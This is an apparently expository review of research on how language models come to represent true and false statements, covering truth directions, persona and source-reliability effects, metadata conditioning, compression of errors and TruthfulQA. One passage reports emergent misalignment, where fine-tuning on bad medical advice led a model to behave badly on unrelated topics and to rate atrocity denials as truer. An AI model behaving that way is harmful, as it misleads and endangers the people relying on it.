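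This experiment shows that the mechanism can work with ordinary sentences, but not that ordinary texts have the required clustering, because the researchers built the clustering into the training data. They also trained on one type of fact at a time and left open whether the direction learned for workplaces would work for birthplaces. This is a considerable gap, because large models have truth directions that carry over between topics.

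### A truth direction without any false text

If every training text is true, the truth bit carries no information, since H₂(1) = 0. The theory still predicts a truth direction, and one develops in the simplest network, which always attends equally to all the tokens so far. This network can separate true texts from false ones even though it was trained only on true ones.

Normalization, which divides a vector by its length, seems to be responsible. It lets a network raise the score for "Paris" either by adding more of the output vector for "Paris" or by removing something else. The gradient, which gives the direction in which training changes the matrix, therefore includes a term that subtracts the subject's own vector. In a simplified version of the network, two large training steps on predicting y and one on predicting y′ are enough to produce all four terms of the circuit. The terms arise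 because they sharpen recall on true texts, and the ability to detect false texts is a by-product.

The result changes when the network can also learn where to attend. At ρ = 1, no truth direction appears. The network soon attends only to the second subject and ignores the first pair, which is noise for predicting y′. A gradient calculation explains why attention moves away from the first pair, but Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why a truth direction still emerges when ρ is below 1.

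According to the entropy argument, a network that keeps using the first pair in that case would have a lower loss, because some texts are false and the pair shows which ones. The argument does not establish that training will find such a network. The proof about training applies to a network that must attend to the first pair, but networks that can attend elsewhere behave as the entropy argument would suggest. The experiments with trainable attention, rather than the theorem, are therefore the best evidence that co-occurrence drives the learning.

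### Do false statements cluster in natural text?

Ravfogel and colleagues use MAVEN-FACT to show that falsehoods cluster in real text. In this set of articles, annotators labelled each mention of an event according to whether it happened. The researchers kept 71,274 mentions with a definite label, from 2,913 articles, and about 2.1% of these were "certain-false". If certain-false mentions were distributed independently, the probability that two mentions were both certain-false would be 0.00044. For two mentions from the same article, it was 0.0009, about twice as high. The share of certain-false mentions also varied between articles 23% more than it would if they were distributed independently.

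These labels record what a text says about an event, not whether the text is true. For *MAVEN-Fact*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) told annotators to judge events only from the text and to ignore outside knowledge. The negative label means that, according to the text, the event certainly did not happen. In one of their examples, a driver brakes but is "unable to stop in time", and the event "stop" receives this label, even though the sentence may be true. If an article describes an invented battle as fact, the battle counts as certain-true.

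The articles also probably contain few falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles, but *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) took them from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles about events. Almost a third are about military conflicts and roughly a tenth about hurricanes.

The clustering has simpler explanations. One is subject matter, since an article about a failed coup will mention several things that never happened. The annotation rules may add to the effect, because some of them have annotators copy a label from one event to another. For example, Li and colleagues told annotators that if an event certainly did not happen, any event marked as its precondition should get the same label.

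A proper test would check the claims in many documents against outside evidence and count how often false ones occur together. The hypothesis may well pass, since people differ in reliability and a writer who believes one conspiracy theory often believes others. But the MAVEN-FACT figures are not evidence for it, so the inference from the artificial world to natural text rests on plausibility and on how large models behave.

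### Signs of the mechanism in large models

If falsehoods cluster in training text, a model should become less confident in the facts after reading false statements. LLaMA3-8B showed this effect in a test using 128 sets of CounterFact sentences about the languages people speak, where the correct word was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones.

A narrower explanation is that the model detects that the passage gives people the wrong languages and continues that pattern. This would still be sensitivity to falsehood, since detecting the pattern requires information about the right languages, but it would not require a general variable for whether a text is true. Putting false sentences about chemistry before a statement about someone's language would help distinguish the two explanations.

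The researchers made the correct word more likely again by shifting the activations at layer 11, where probes worked best. The shift was three times the gap between the average "true" and "false" activations. They report no comparison with an arbitrary shift of the same size, so this is only partial evidence that the truth direction influences what the model predicts.

They also looked for the two phases in Pythia-6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI, which released copies saved during training. Each test joined four CounterFact statements, with the first three either all true or all false. The entropy gap measures how much more spread out the model's prediction was after a false context than after a true one. The probe score is the chance that a probe ranks a true context above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

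| Training step | Correct completions | Entropy gap | Probe score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

All three measures rise together for most of training, so memorizing and encoding truth are not clearly separate phases. However, the entropy gap keeps widening after recall has largely levelled off. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because a real model keeps encountering new facts. If each fact has its own two phases, the average over thousands of facts would look gradual, but the table is not enough to confirm this.

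In Pythia, the paper found no evidence that normalization creates the separation. Instead, the truth signal built up gradually over many layers. The paper describes its circuit as one possible mechanism and probably not the only one. The results from the large models therefore support the prediction that false context lowers confidence, but not the mechanism found in the small network.

Even the apparently steady progress in Pythia may depend on the choice of test. CounterFact creates false statements by swapping attributes, so many of them probably sound wrong as well as being wrong. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* used common misconceptions and surprising truths, whose truth doesn't match how they sound, and found the switching back and forth described earlier.

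### What the truth bit stands for

In the artificial world, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that appears with it most often, and the network can learn g only from this frequency. If most texts paired a subject with a popular myth instead of its correct attribute, the network would memorize the myth and treat the correct statement as a mismatch. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the truth encodings found in earlier work as consistency with the majority of the training examples. Their experiments were not designed to test whether large models learn anything beyond frequency.

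Their falsehoods are also unusually simple. When T = 0, the attributes are random, so the network can only make less confident predictions. Real falsehoods tend to be specific. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax makes "flat" more likely as a description of the Earth, but it doesn't make "triangular" much more likely. The circuit could help a model assign a lower probability to "round", but predicting "flat" would require information about conspiracy theories. A representation of what kind of author wrote the text would provide that information, and it might make a general truth bit less useful.

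### Later work on recall and on concepts

The circuit must recall the right fact. In the artificial world each subject has only one, but a real subject such as France has several, including a capital, a currency and an official language. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by four of the same five researchers, studies small networks that store several facts about each subject. The vector for a subject became approximately a sum of vectors for its attributes, and a small feed-forward network selected the attribute the question was about. When the researchers gave the subjects suitable new vectors, this selector retrieved an entirely new set of facts without retraining. The paper does not study truth, but a general selector could help explain how a single comparison might serve many types of fact.

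Other work from 2026 suggests that a single truth direction is a simplification. If a model detects falsehoods by comparing them with what it remembers, the signal should weaken for facts it does not know. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports something similar in small language models. The more facts a model could not produce, the more a single direction underperformed a probe that could use all the activations. This gap suggests that models also have information about truth outside that direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later ones for reasoning tasks. A model could still use comparison when reasoning, but it would first have to work out an answer instead of looking one up.

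A more general theory explains why there should be a direction at all without proposing a particular circuit. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the text so far and the next token. A language model computes the score of a possible next token y after a context x by multiplying a vector for the context, f(x), with a vector for the token. If training has succeeded, the resulting probabilities match the real ones, which depend on how likely each combination of concepts is given the context. Comparing the two expressions for enough different tokens gives

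f(x) ≈ A log p(c | x) + b,

where log p(c | x) lists the log probability of every combination of concepts, and A and b are the same for all contexts. If two contexts differ only in one two-valued concept, their vectors differ along a direction belonging to that concept. A linear probe can read the concept, and adding the direction changes how likely the model treats it as being. If the truth bit T is one of the concepts, a truth direction follows.

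The theorem assumes idealized conditions in which training has found the real probabilities, and the context and next token together almost determine the hidden concepts. In simulations, probes became more accurate when the visible data revealed more about the concepts, as the theory predicts. Liu and colleagues also tested 27 two-valued concepts in Llama and Pythia models. The direction for each concept lined up much more with the probe for that concept than with the probes for the others. These concepts came from an analogy test, so the results support the general theory but do not directly test truth.

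This account also fits the experiments at ρ = 1 better than the simplest network does. If every text is true, T never varies, so a model has no hidden truth concept to recover. However, the theorem describes the vector just before the model's output, so it doesn't explain why the LLaMA3-8B probes worked best much earlier, at layer 11 of 32.

The theory also takes the list of concepts as given. It would predict a direction for "this text is true", but it would equally predict one for "this text agrees with what most people write" or "this text sounds like an encyclopedia" if those variables shaped the text. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) extends the theory by describing a model's representations as a linear mixture of the log probabilities of individual concepts. A probe trained on true and false statements could pick up several concepts at once if they usually occur together. The co-occurrence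 hypothesis suggests why truth might be one of the concepts, but similar reasoning applies to anything else that persists through a text and helps predict the next word.

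## How modelling reliable and unreliable sources separates true from false

In the artificial world, a model can infer the truth bit only by comparing a text with facts it has memorized. Information about the author can help even when the facts are unfamiliar. People who know little about a country often believe a news report about it because they trust the newspaper. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that language models separate true from false in much the same way.

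### The persona hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues use "agent" to mean a source of text, such as the BBC or the conspiracy site InfoWars. Agents differ in what they believe and how they write, so a model can predict the next words better if it infers what kind of agent wrote the text. This alone would not give the model a general notion of truth, because no agent is right about everything. But Joshi and colleagues also hypothesise that reliable agents resemble one another. For example, these agents may write formally and agree on many facts, so a model can group them into a persona, a cluster of agents with shared features. If a new text has those features, the model can predict that it will be right about other topics too.

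Suppose half of all writers are right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Before reading anything, a model should give a statement a 50% chance of being true. After one true statement, the chance that the same writer's next statement is true rises to 82%, and after two, to 89%. But if every writer were right about a different half of all topics, a true statement about vaccines would reveal little about whether the writer was right about the climate. The hypothesis therefore predicts that models can learn a general distinction between true and false only if reliability carries over from one topic to another.

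### Tests on a language model

Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. If a model infers a persona from the context, its activations should indicate whether its answer will be true before it generates the answer. They trained probes to predict this from the model's activations on the question alone. The best probe reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 65%. Probes did no better than chance on the instructions that preceded the question, and improved as the model processed more of the question.

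This is weak evidence for personas. The probes were right at most about 70% of the time. Alpaca answered only 39% of the test questions truthfully, so a probe that always predicted a false answer would have been right about 61% of the time. A model might also represent that a question is difficult without inferring anything about an author. The topic doesn't fully explain the result, because the probes beat chance in five of the six largest categories. But they did much better on economics than on stereotypes, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that there may be several smaller clusters of truthful agents. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), which builds on the persona view, cites later work consistent with this suggestion, in which some truth directions are general and others are specific to one domain.

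In the second test, the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on some of the questions and checked whether it became more truthful on the others. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning that blood type does not affect personality should not help with a question about the climate. As controls, the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on the same number of questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets. The researchers and an automatic judge rated the answers. The researchers also rated answers to questions from a separate set of misconceptions.

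| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human raters | Other misconceptions, human raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Fine-tuning Alpaca on a few labels had a wide effect, and a fifth of TruthfulQA worked as well as four fifths. This suggests that fine-tuning selected a behaviour that Alpaca had already learned. The improvement is not itself derived truth-tracking, because the fine-tuning trained Alpaca to give true answers.

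That behaviour may be narrower than truthfulness. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca could have improved by learning to reject the assumption. On the other misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points. Training on false answers lowered it by 23 points, so there is stronger evidence that untruthfulness carries over to new datasets than that truthfulness does.

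Training on TriviaQA made Alpaca less truthful even though the TriviaQA answers are also true, which is slightly awkward for the persona explanation too. Joshi and colleagues expected the control datasets to have little effect because people have no popular false answers to such questions, so a correct answer is weak evidence of which persona is speaking. Their explanation is plausible, but the result would also fit a model that had learned a habit specific to TruthfulQA.

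### An artificial world with and without truthful agents

The persona hypothesis also requires the truthful agents in the training text to have something in common. To test this, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on equations written by artificial agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, if an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, a truthful agent given 3 and 2 would usually answer 5, and an untruthful agent would usually answer 1.

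In one version of the experiment, agents A and B used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and agents C and D used it at most 20% of the time. In the other, each of the four agents was truthful about a different set of operators. The researchers trained probes on half the operators to predict whether the model would give the true answer, then tested them on the other half. The probes scored higher, and their scores varied less between runs, in the first version, where A and B were mostly truthful about every operator.

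Another experiment used seven agents and four operators. In training, the model saw agents D to G use only three of the operators, and the researchers tested what it predicted they would answer for the fourth. G was truthful about all three and D about none. When the training data also contained a group of agents who were truthful about all four operators, the model tended to predict a true answer from G on the fourth operator and a false one from D. When no agent was truthful about all four, it tended to predict a false answer from G. The agent most similar to G in that training data was wrong about the fourth operator, and the model extended this error to G.

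This is the best evidence in the paper that the structure of the training text matters. The true answers were in the data both times, but when they came from agents with nothing in common, the model had no shared feature to connect them by. The task was easier than it would be with real text, though. Every equation came with its agent's name, while real authors are often anonymous. True answers were also as easy to compute as false ones, but in real text a myth may be simpler than the correct explanation.

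The model still seemed to represent the true answer when it gave a false one. Probes could decode both the true and the false answer from its activations with at least 79% accuracy, whichever agent came before the equation. Control probes for an unrelated operation stayed below 48%. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the persona.

### Playing a role

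If large models work in the same way, adopting an unreliable persona should change their output without changing what they represent as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* on Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller model, using ten historical figures and five typical people from past eras. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed. One of Darwin's was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

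The researchers used a probe trained on ordinary factual statements, scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also presented each false claim as the model's own statement and challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked the model questions whose answers depended on the claim.

Role-play changed Llama's words much more than its representations. Llama always identified itself as the character when given a prompt describing it, and did so 98% of the time after fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. But fine-tuning raised the probe score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, which is still nearer to false than to true. When challenged, the model usually withdrew the false claim, often while staying in character, but it defended 65% of the true statements that the character would have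 accepted.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with two deeper kinds of training. One was a longer form of character training based on a written account of the character's voice and worldview. The other was fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment, where narrow training on harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. The results for Llama were:

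| Training | Rise in probe score of false claims | Defended them when challenged | Reasoned from them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The comparison is imperfect because the medical-advice model was tested on different claims. Its scores rose by 0.28 for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed people who committed them. Scores for neutral falsehoods barely changed, so the model still distinguished true from false in general. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, because the effect was still smaller in character models given the same amount of training as the medical-advice models.

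Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while harmful advice partly changes the model's view of the world. Longer character training falls in between. It lowered the probe scores of truths that the character's era rejected. Compared with the original model, the trained Llama was also 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern facts that the character could not have known.

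These results count against a simple version of the persona hypothesis. If the truth direction encoded only what the current speaker would say, playing Darwin should have made Llama represent the aether as real. Instead, the direction that separates statements a character would believe from those it would reject was almost at right angles to the truth direction. Llama seems to represent both what Darwin would say and something closer to what is true. The second representation could still be of what reliable modern writers say, since the probe learned from modern facts. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that it may track how likely or coherent a statement is.

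### Learning more from some sources than others

A persona affects which learned information a model repeats, and the source of a text can affect how much the model learns from it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed the effect of source by giving famous people random aliases. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on definitions, which linked an alias such as "xyz" to a name such as Cleopatra, and on separate questions and answers that used only the alias. Each definition contained one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers about that alias, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did.

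In a second stage, the researchers gave the model new definitions without questions. They then asked about the new aliases, scoring the answers as if every new definition were correct. The model did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs.

The second stage did not reward this difference. The model learned to predict the definitions equally well whichever tag they had, and the stage contained no questions to answer. The first stage had changed what the model would learn from later text, which is why the researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning. They think it may be one way language models come to believe true facts about the world.

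The tag could even outweigh the evidence. When the researchers made the reliable tag mark correct definitions, and the unreliable tag false ones, only 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not have a full explanation. Their main suggestion is that the first stage changes the model so that learning a definition with the reliable tag also shifts its answers about that alias in the right direction. They measured the parameter changes that definitions and answers would each cause, and the two were better aligned for the reliable tag. It remains puzzling that, when asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did best on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen. It may have learned to discount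 the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one.

Real texts seldom have such tags, but they do have a style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. A newspaper-style text might give someone one birthplace and employer, and a novel-style text different ones. After fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on both, they counted how often it gave the newspaper's version a higher probability. No preference would be 50%, and the results were:

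- 64% for newspapers over novels;
- 61% for newspapers over social media;
- 60% for good spelling over poor spelling.

The people were invented, so neither version was true, and the model could favour one only because of how the texts were written. The model also preferred the newspaper version when the test sentences were in the style of a novel. In a separate test on Pythia models, larger models preferred newspapers over social media more strongly.

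### Labelling the source during pre-training

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a label could help a model store facts. They trained models on artificial biographies. One eighth of the text was about people who each appeared 100 times, and the rest was "junk" about 100 million people, most of whom appeared rarely or never. The junk could cut the models' capacity for the repeated facts by a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special token at the start of every text about the repeated people, without telling the model what it meant, the reduction shrank to a factor of 2.

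Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token that marks useful biographies to a web domain such as wikipedia.org, and conclude that models can identify knowledge-rich domains on their own. But the useful biographies differed from the junk in how often their facts were repeated, not in how accurate they were. By this standard, a site that repeated the same few myths would also count as useful.

Labels also help when models train on real web pages. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web domain in front of each document for the first 90% of pre-training and left it out for the rest. Their model did as well after 160 billion tokens as one trained without the domains did after 240 billion. Adding a domain to the prompt also changed the model's score on a test of common sense, from 54.7% with no domain to 53.6% with the message board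 4chan's and 60.9% with that of a trivia site, factmonster.com. Gao and colleagues concluded from tests with scrambled addresses that the labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

Later findings differed on which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels made no difference. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) then got the same saving with quality scores that were at least ten times finer. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that labels helped on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones, perhaps because a short prompt contains too little information about its source.

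These studies mostly measured general knowledge and reasoning, and the quality scores rated how educational a page was. They show that models learn faster when they are given a text's source, but they don't show that models learn more truths than falsehoods.

### Style is easy to imitate

Inferring reliability from style can fail because anyone can easily write a false text with correct spelling in the style of a newspaper. Gao and colleagues improved their model's performance with invented web addresses such as factquizmaster.com, so a source does not have to exist as long as it looks right.

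Li and colleagues showed that the preference for newspapers depends on which texts agree with one another. They first tested newspapers with invented names. When other texts agreed with one group of papers nine times out of ten, the model came to favour what that group said about new people as well. When other texts supported novels and newspapers equally, the original preference for newspapers disappeared, and when they agreed with the novels nine times out of ten, it reversed. A model trained mostly on texts that repeat a conspiracy theory could therefore learn to favour the style of conspiracy sites, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of a similar risk.

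Models also favour some sources over others when the conflicting texts are in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, places and things. Overall, the models favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. It isn't clear where such rankings come from. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' rankings of real sources did not match how often each name appeared in the same document as "journalistic standards" in public training data, though this is a crude measure of reputation.

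Repetition alone overturned the ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. When they showed a social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. When they showed it once but attributed it to two users, the models still favoured the government's table. Repeating the text therefore had more effect than adding a second source. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

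## Learning from text that contradicts itself

Style and repetition can both help a model choose between conflicting claims. Suppose neither helps, because half the solutions to a maths problem are correct, half are wrong, and they look alike. The model then minimises its log loss by giving the correct solution a probability of 0.5. Giving it 0.59 would raise the average loss by about 0.024 bits. Since favouring the correct solution makes predictions slightly worse, a model that still favours it most likely does so because correct solutions are easier to learn.

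### The compression idea

Correct answers may be easier to learn because one rule covers all of them. A training set might contain 1,000 multiplication problems, each with a correct answer and a wrong one. A short description of multiplication is enough to produce every correct answer. If each wrong answer is picked at random from 18 possible errors, no rule produces them, and a model has to memorize them one by one. Recording the errors takes log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 bits per problem, or about 4,200 bits in total.

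Krestnikov (2026) sets out this idea in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Let T₁ be the correct rules, T₂ the source of the false answers, and zᵢ a record of which of the two produced answer aᵢ. If L is the length of a description in bits, an ideal compressor minimizes

L(T₁) + L(T₂) + L(z₁, …, zₙ) + Σᵢ L(aᵢ | T_zᵢ).

When the errors are random, the last term is small for correct answers and large for false ones, so a learner of this kind should favour the correct answers. When the errors are coherent, meaning that they all follow one false rule such as a(b + c) = ab + c, the false answers take as few bits to describe as the correct ones, and truth should have no advantage. If each false answer follows one of N false rules chosen at random, the learner needs another log₂ N bits per answer to record which rule was used, so truth should regain some advantage.

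### Why pairwise tests mislead

Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems with equal numbers of correct and false solutions. For 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, the correct solution ends in 2x + 15, and one with a random error might end in 2x + 11. Under the false rule above, 3 × (2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5, and the same mistake appears in every problem of that type.

The usual test checks whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a false one. Suppose half the solutions to a problem in the training text are correct, and the other half are split equally among ten false forms. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each false one 0.05. It passes the test against every false form, although it has no preference for truth.

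Krestnikov's corrected measure divides the probability a model gives the correct solution by the total probability it gives that solution and every false one the error generator can produce. A model that has no preference and only copies frequencies now scores 50%, however many forms the errors take. This score is the frequency-matching null.

In models with 86 million parameters, the correct solution won 87.4% of the pairwise comparisons against random errors, but its corrected share was 59.0%. The table shows the corrected share for training text in which every problem appeared with both a correct and a false solution, and for text in which each problem appeared with only one of the two.

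| Parameters | Random errors, both solutions shown | Random errors, one solution shown | One false rule, one solution shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

Small models are bad at the maths, so their low figures don't show a preference for errors. In a related test, the smallest model assigned only 64.1% of the probability to correct solutions, even when its training text contained no false ones. For a model with 86 million parameters, the figure was 99.7%.

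When the false solutions all followed a single rule, models of every size showed no preference for truth. They favored the true solution in 43.5% to 48.8% of cases when both solutions appeared in the text. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to length, since the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities.

These figures come from the fourth version of the paper, dated November 2026. In it, Krestnikov withdraws three claims from the first version: that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, that it appears at every model size, and that coherent errors push accuracy below chance.

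### Predictable errors

The compression idea led to a wrong prediction about several false rules. As Krestnikov raised the number of randomly mixed rules from two to ten, pairwise accuracy rose from 79% to 90%, but the corrected share fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. The extra rules split the false answers into more forms, which inflated pairwise accuracy.

Another experiment used false rules that needed 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants. If the compression idea is right, longer rules should make the false answers less attractive. But at 86 million parameters the corrected shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so the shortest rule did worst against the truth. The one-constant rule is the only exception to the finding that models do not filter out a single false rule. Its share was above 50% at all four model sizes tested, and Krestnikov leaves open which property of the rule explains this.

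The share did change when models could learn which error would appear. In this experiment, each false answer was the correct product plus an offset from a fixed table of ten. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem selected the offset, so all the false answers to problems with a 3 in that position might be 7 too high. In harder versions, the offset depended on two or three digits. In another, the error depended on all the numbers in the problem, and the models never learned the pattern. The results for models with 474 million parameters were:

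| What determined the error | Correct solution's share against all possible errors | Share against the one error in the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 54.9% | – |
| All the numbers | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Three digits | 48.8% | 91.6% |
| Two digits | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| One digit | 43.4% | 65.1% |

In the one-digit version, the model still gave the correct solution more probability than the error that the digit selected, by about 65 to 35. The correct solution received only about 43% of the total probability because the model also gave some to the other possible errors. These figures imply that the selected error received roughly 23% and all the other errors together about a third. The correct solution's share stayed close to 43% in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters.

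A share below 50% could mean the models had moved towards the false system, or only that they were less sure of the correct answer. Krestnikov saved probability ratios but not the models, so we cannot tell which from the data. The texts with random errors also contained different problems from the texts with predictable errors, and the two sets might have differed in difficulty.

None of the experiments measured compression itself. A predictable error also takes less space to store, so the results are consistent with models favoring whatever is more compressible. However, Krestnikov now treats compression only as the motivation for the work. The experiments also do not show how models used in practice handle contradictions between real bodies of knowledge.

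The corrected measure rarely works on natural text, because nobody can list every possible error. Krestnikov tried it on Wikipedia paragraphs with one name replaced, where each paragraph had about 2,800 possible false versions. Even a model trained on unaltered paragraphs gave the correct name only 5.6% of the probability. The pairwise test is fair if the same replacements apply throughout the text, because each paragraph then has only one false version. Models trained on equal amounts of true and consistently altered text preferred the true paragraph 46–49% of the time, so they did not filter out the consistent falsehoods.

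### How independent errors cancel

A model can be right more often than its training text without giving the truth any more probability than the text does. Suppose the text gives the correct answer 50% of the time and each of ten errors 5% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and always outputs the most probable answer will always be right. Splitting the errors this way makes a pairwise test misleading, but it improves the model's answers. When Krestnikov's models with 86 million parameters generated solutions by choosing the most probable output, those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained on one false rule solved 35.5%.

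*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) develops this point by examining how a model trained to imitate people can outperform all of them. Suppose five writers each know a different fifth of a subject and guess at random among ten possible answers on the rest. Each writer is right 28% of the time. On any question, on average, 28% of the writers' answers are correct and 8% go to each of the nine wrong options. A model that reproduces these frequencies is also right 28% of the time, but one that always gives the most common answer is right every time.

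Developers control this choice with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model samples answers according to their probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely answers. In the usual method, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises the probability of the correct answer in the example from 28% to 58%. At temperature 0, the model always gives the most likely answer.

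Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best of the experts it imitates. Its probabilities are the average of theirs, so its expected score is the average of their scores. Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a majority vote among the experts, which can score higher than any one of them.

They tested this on chess by training 50-million-parameter models on games from the website Lichess. The training data for each model included only games between players below a certain rating, recorded as moves and a final result, without the players' ratings or the rules. At a temperature near 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The gain came largely from a small number of positions where the model avoided blunders that individual players might have made.

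The third model, which was trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think its games were not varied enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but players rated 1500 may share weaknesses that a vote cannot remove. In the common positions the researchers could measure, moves were less varied in the games with the higher rating limit. This fits their explanation, but three models are too few to establish it.

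For factual questions, this mechanism requires only that people's mistakes vary more than their correct answers do. It can work whether or not the model represents the most common answer as true. It fails when people share a mistake. If 60% of writers repeat the same myth, a model at temperature 1 repeats it 60% of the time, and a model at temperature 0 repeats it every time.

### Popular falsehoods

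A popular myth is like one of Krestnikov's coherent errors, except that it may also be more common than the truth. Krestnikov varied how often the false rule appeared in training the smallest models. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed it, they preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. Comparing solutions in pairs is fair here because each problem had only one false form.

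Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions, to test for errors of this kind. They distinguish two reasons why a model might answer falsely. One is that it may not have learned its training text well enough, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is 152,643. The other is that it may have learned to repeat a false answer that has a high probability in the training text, which they call an imitative falsehood. For example, a model might say that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis. Training on more text of the same kind should reduce the first kind of error and increase imitative falsehoods.

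The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model described what a mirror is, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The models always gave their most likely answer, which does not help when many people share the same error.

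Part of this trend could come from small models' vagueness, because Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful. But larger models also did worse when choosing between given answers. The questions might also have been hard for reasons unrelated to misconceptions, since the researchers had discarded many that GPT-3 answered correctly. To check, they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, and larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original questions made little difference. The evidence for imitation is therefore fairly good, at least for the models of 2021.

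Scores are now much higher. Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee (2025) tested seven models on *KatotohananQA*, a Filipino translation of the benchmark, and on the English version. In English, GPT-5 scored 97.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 97.3%. These scores can't be compared directly with the 58% from 2021, because the newer models chose between two answers, so guessing would have scored 50%, and because the questions had been public for four years. Some models' scores depended on the language. DeepSeek V3 scored 84.7% in English but 57.2% in Filipino, while GPT-5 scored the same in both.

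The true answers also differ from the false ones in style. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with the two-choice version. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that models scored about the same on both versions, which suggests that the models had not relied much on the flaw.

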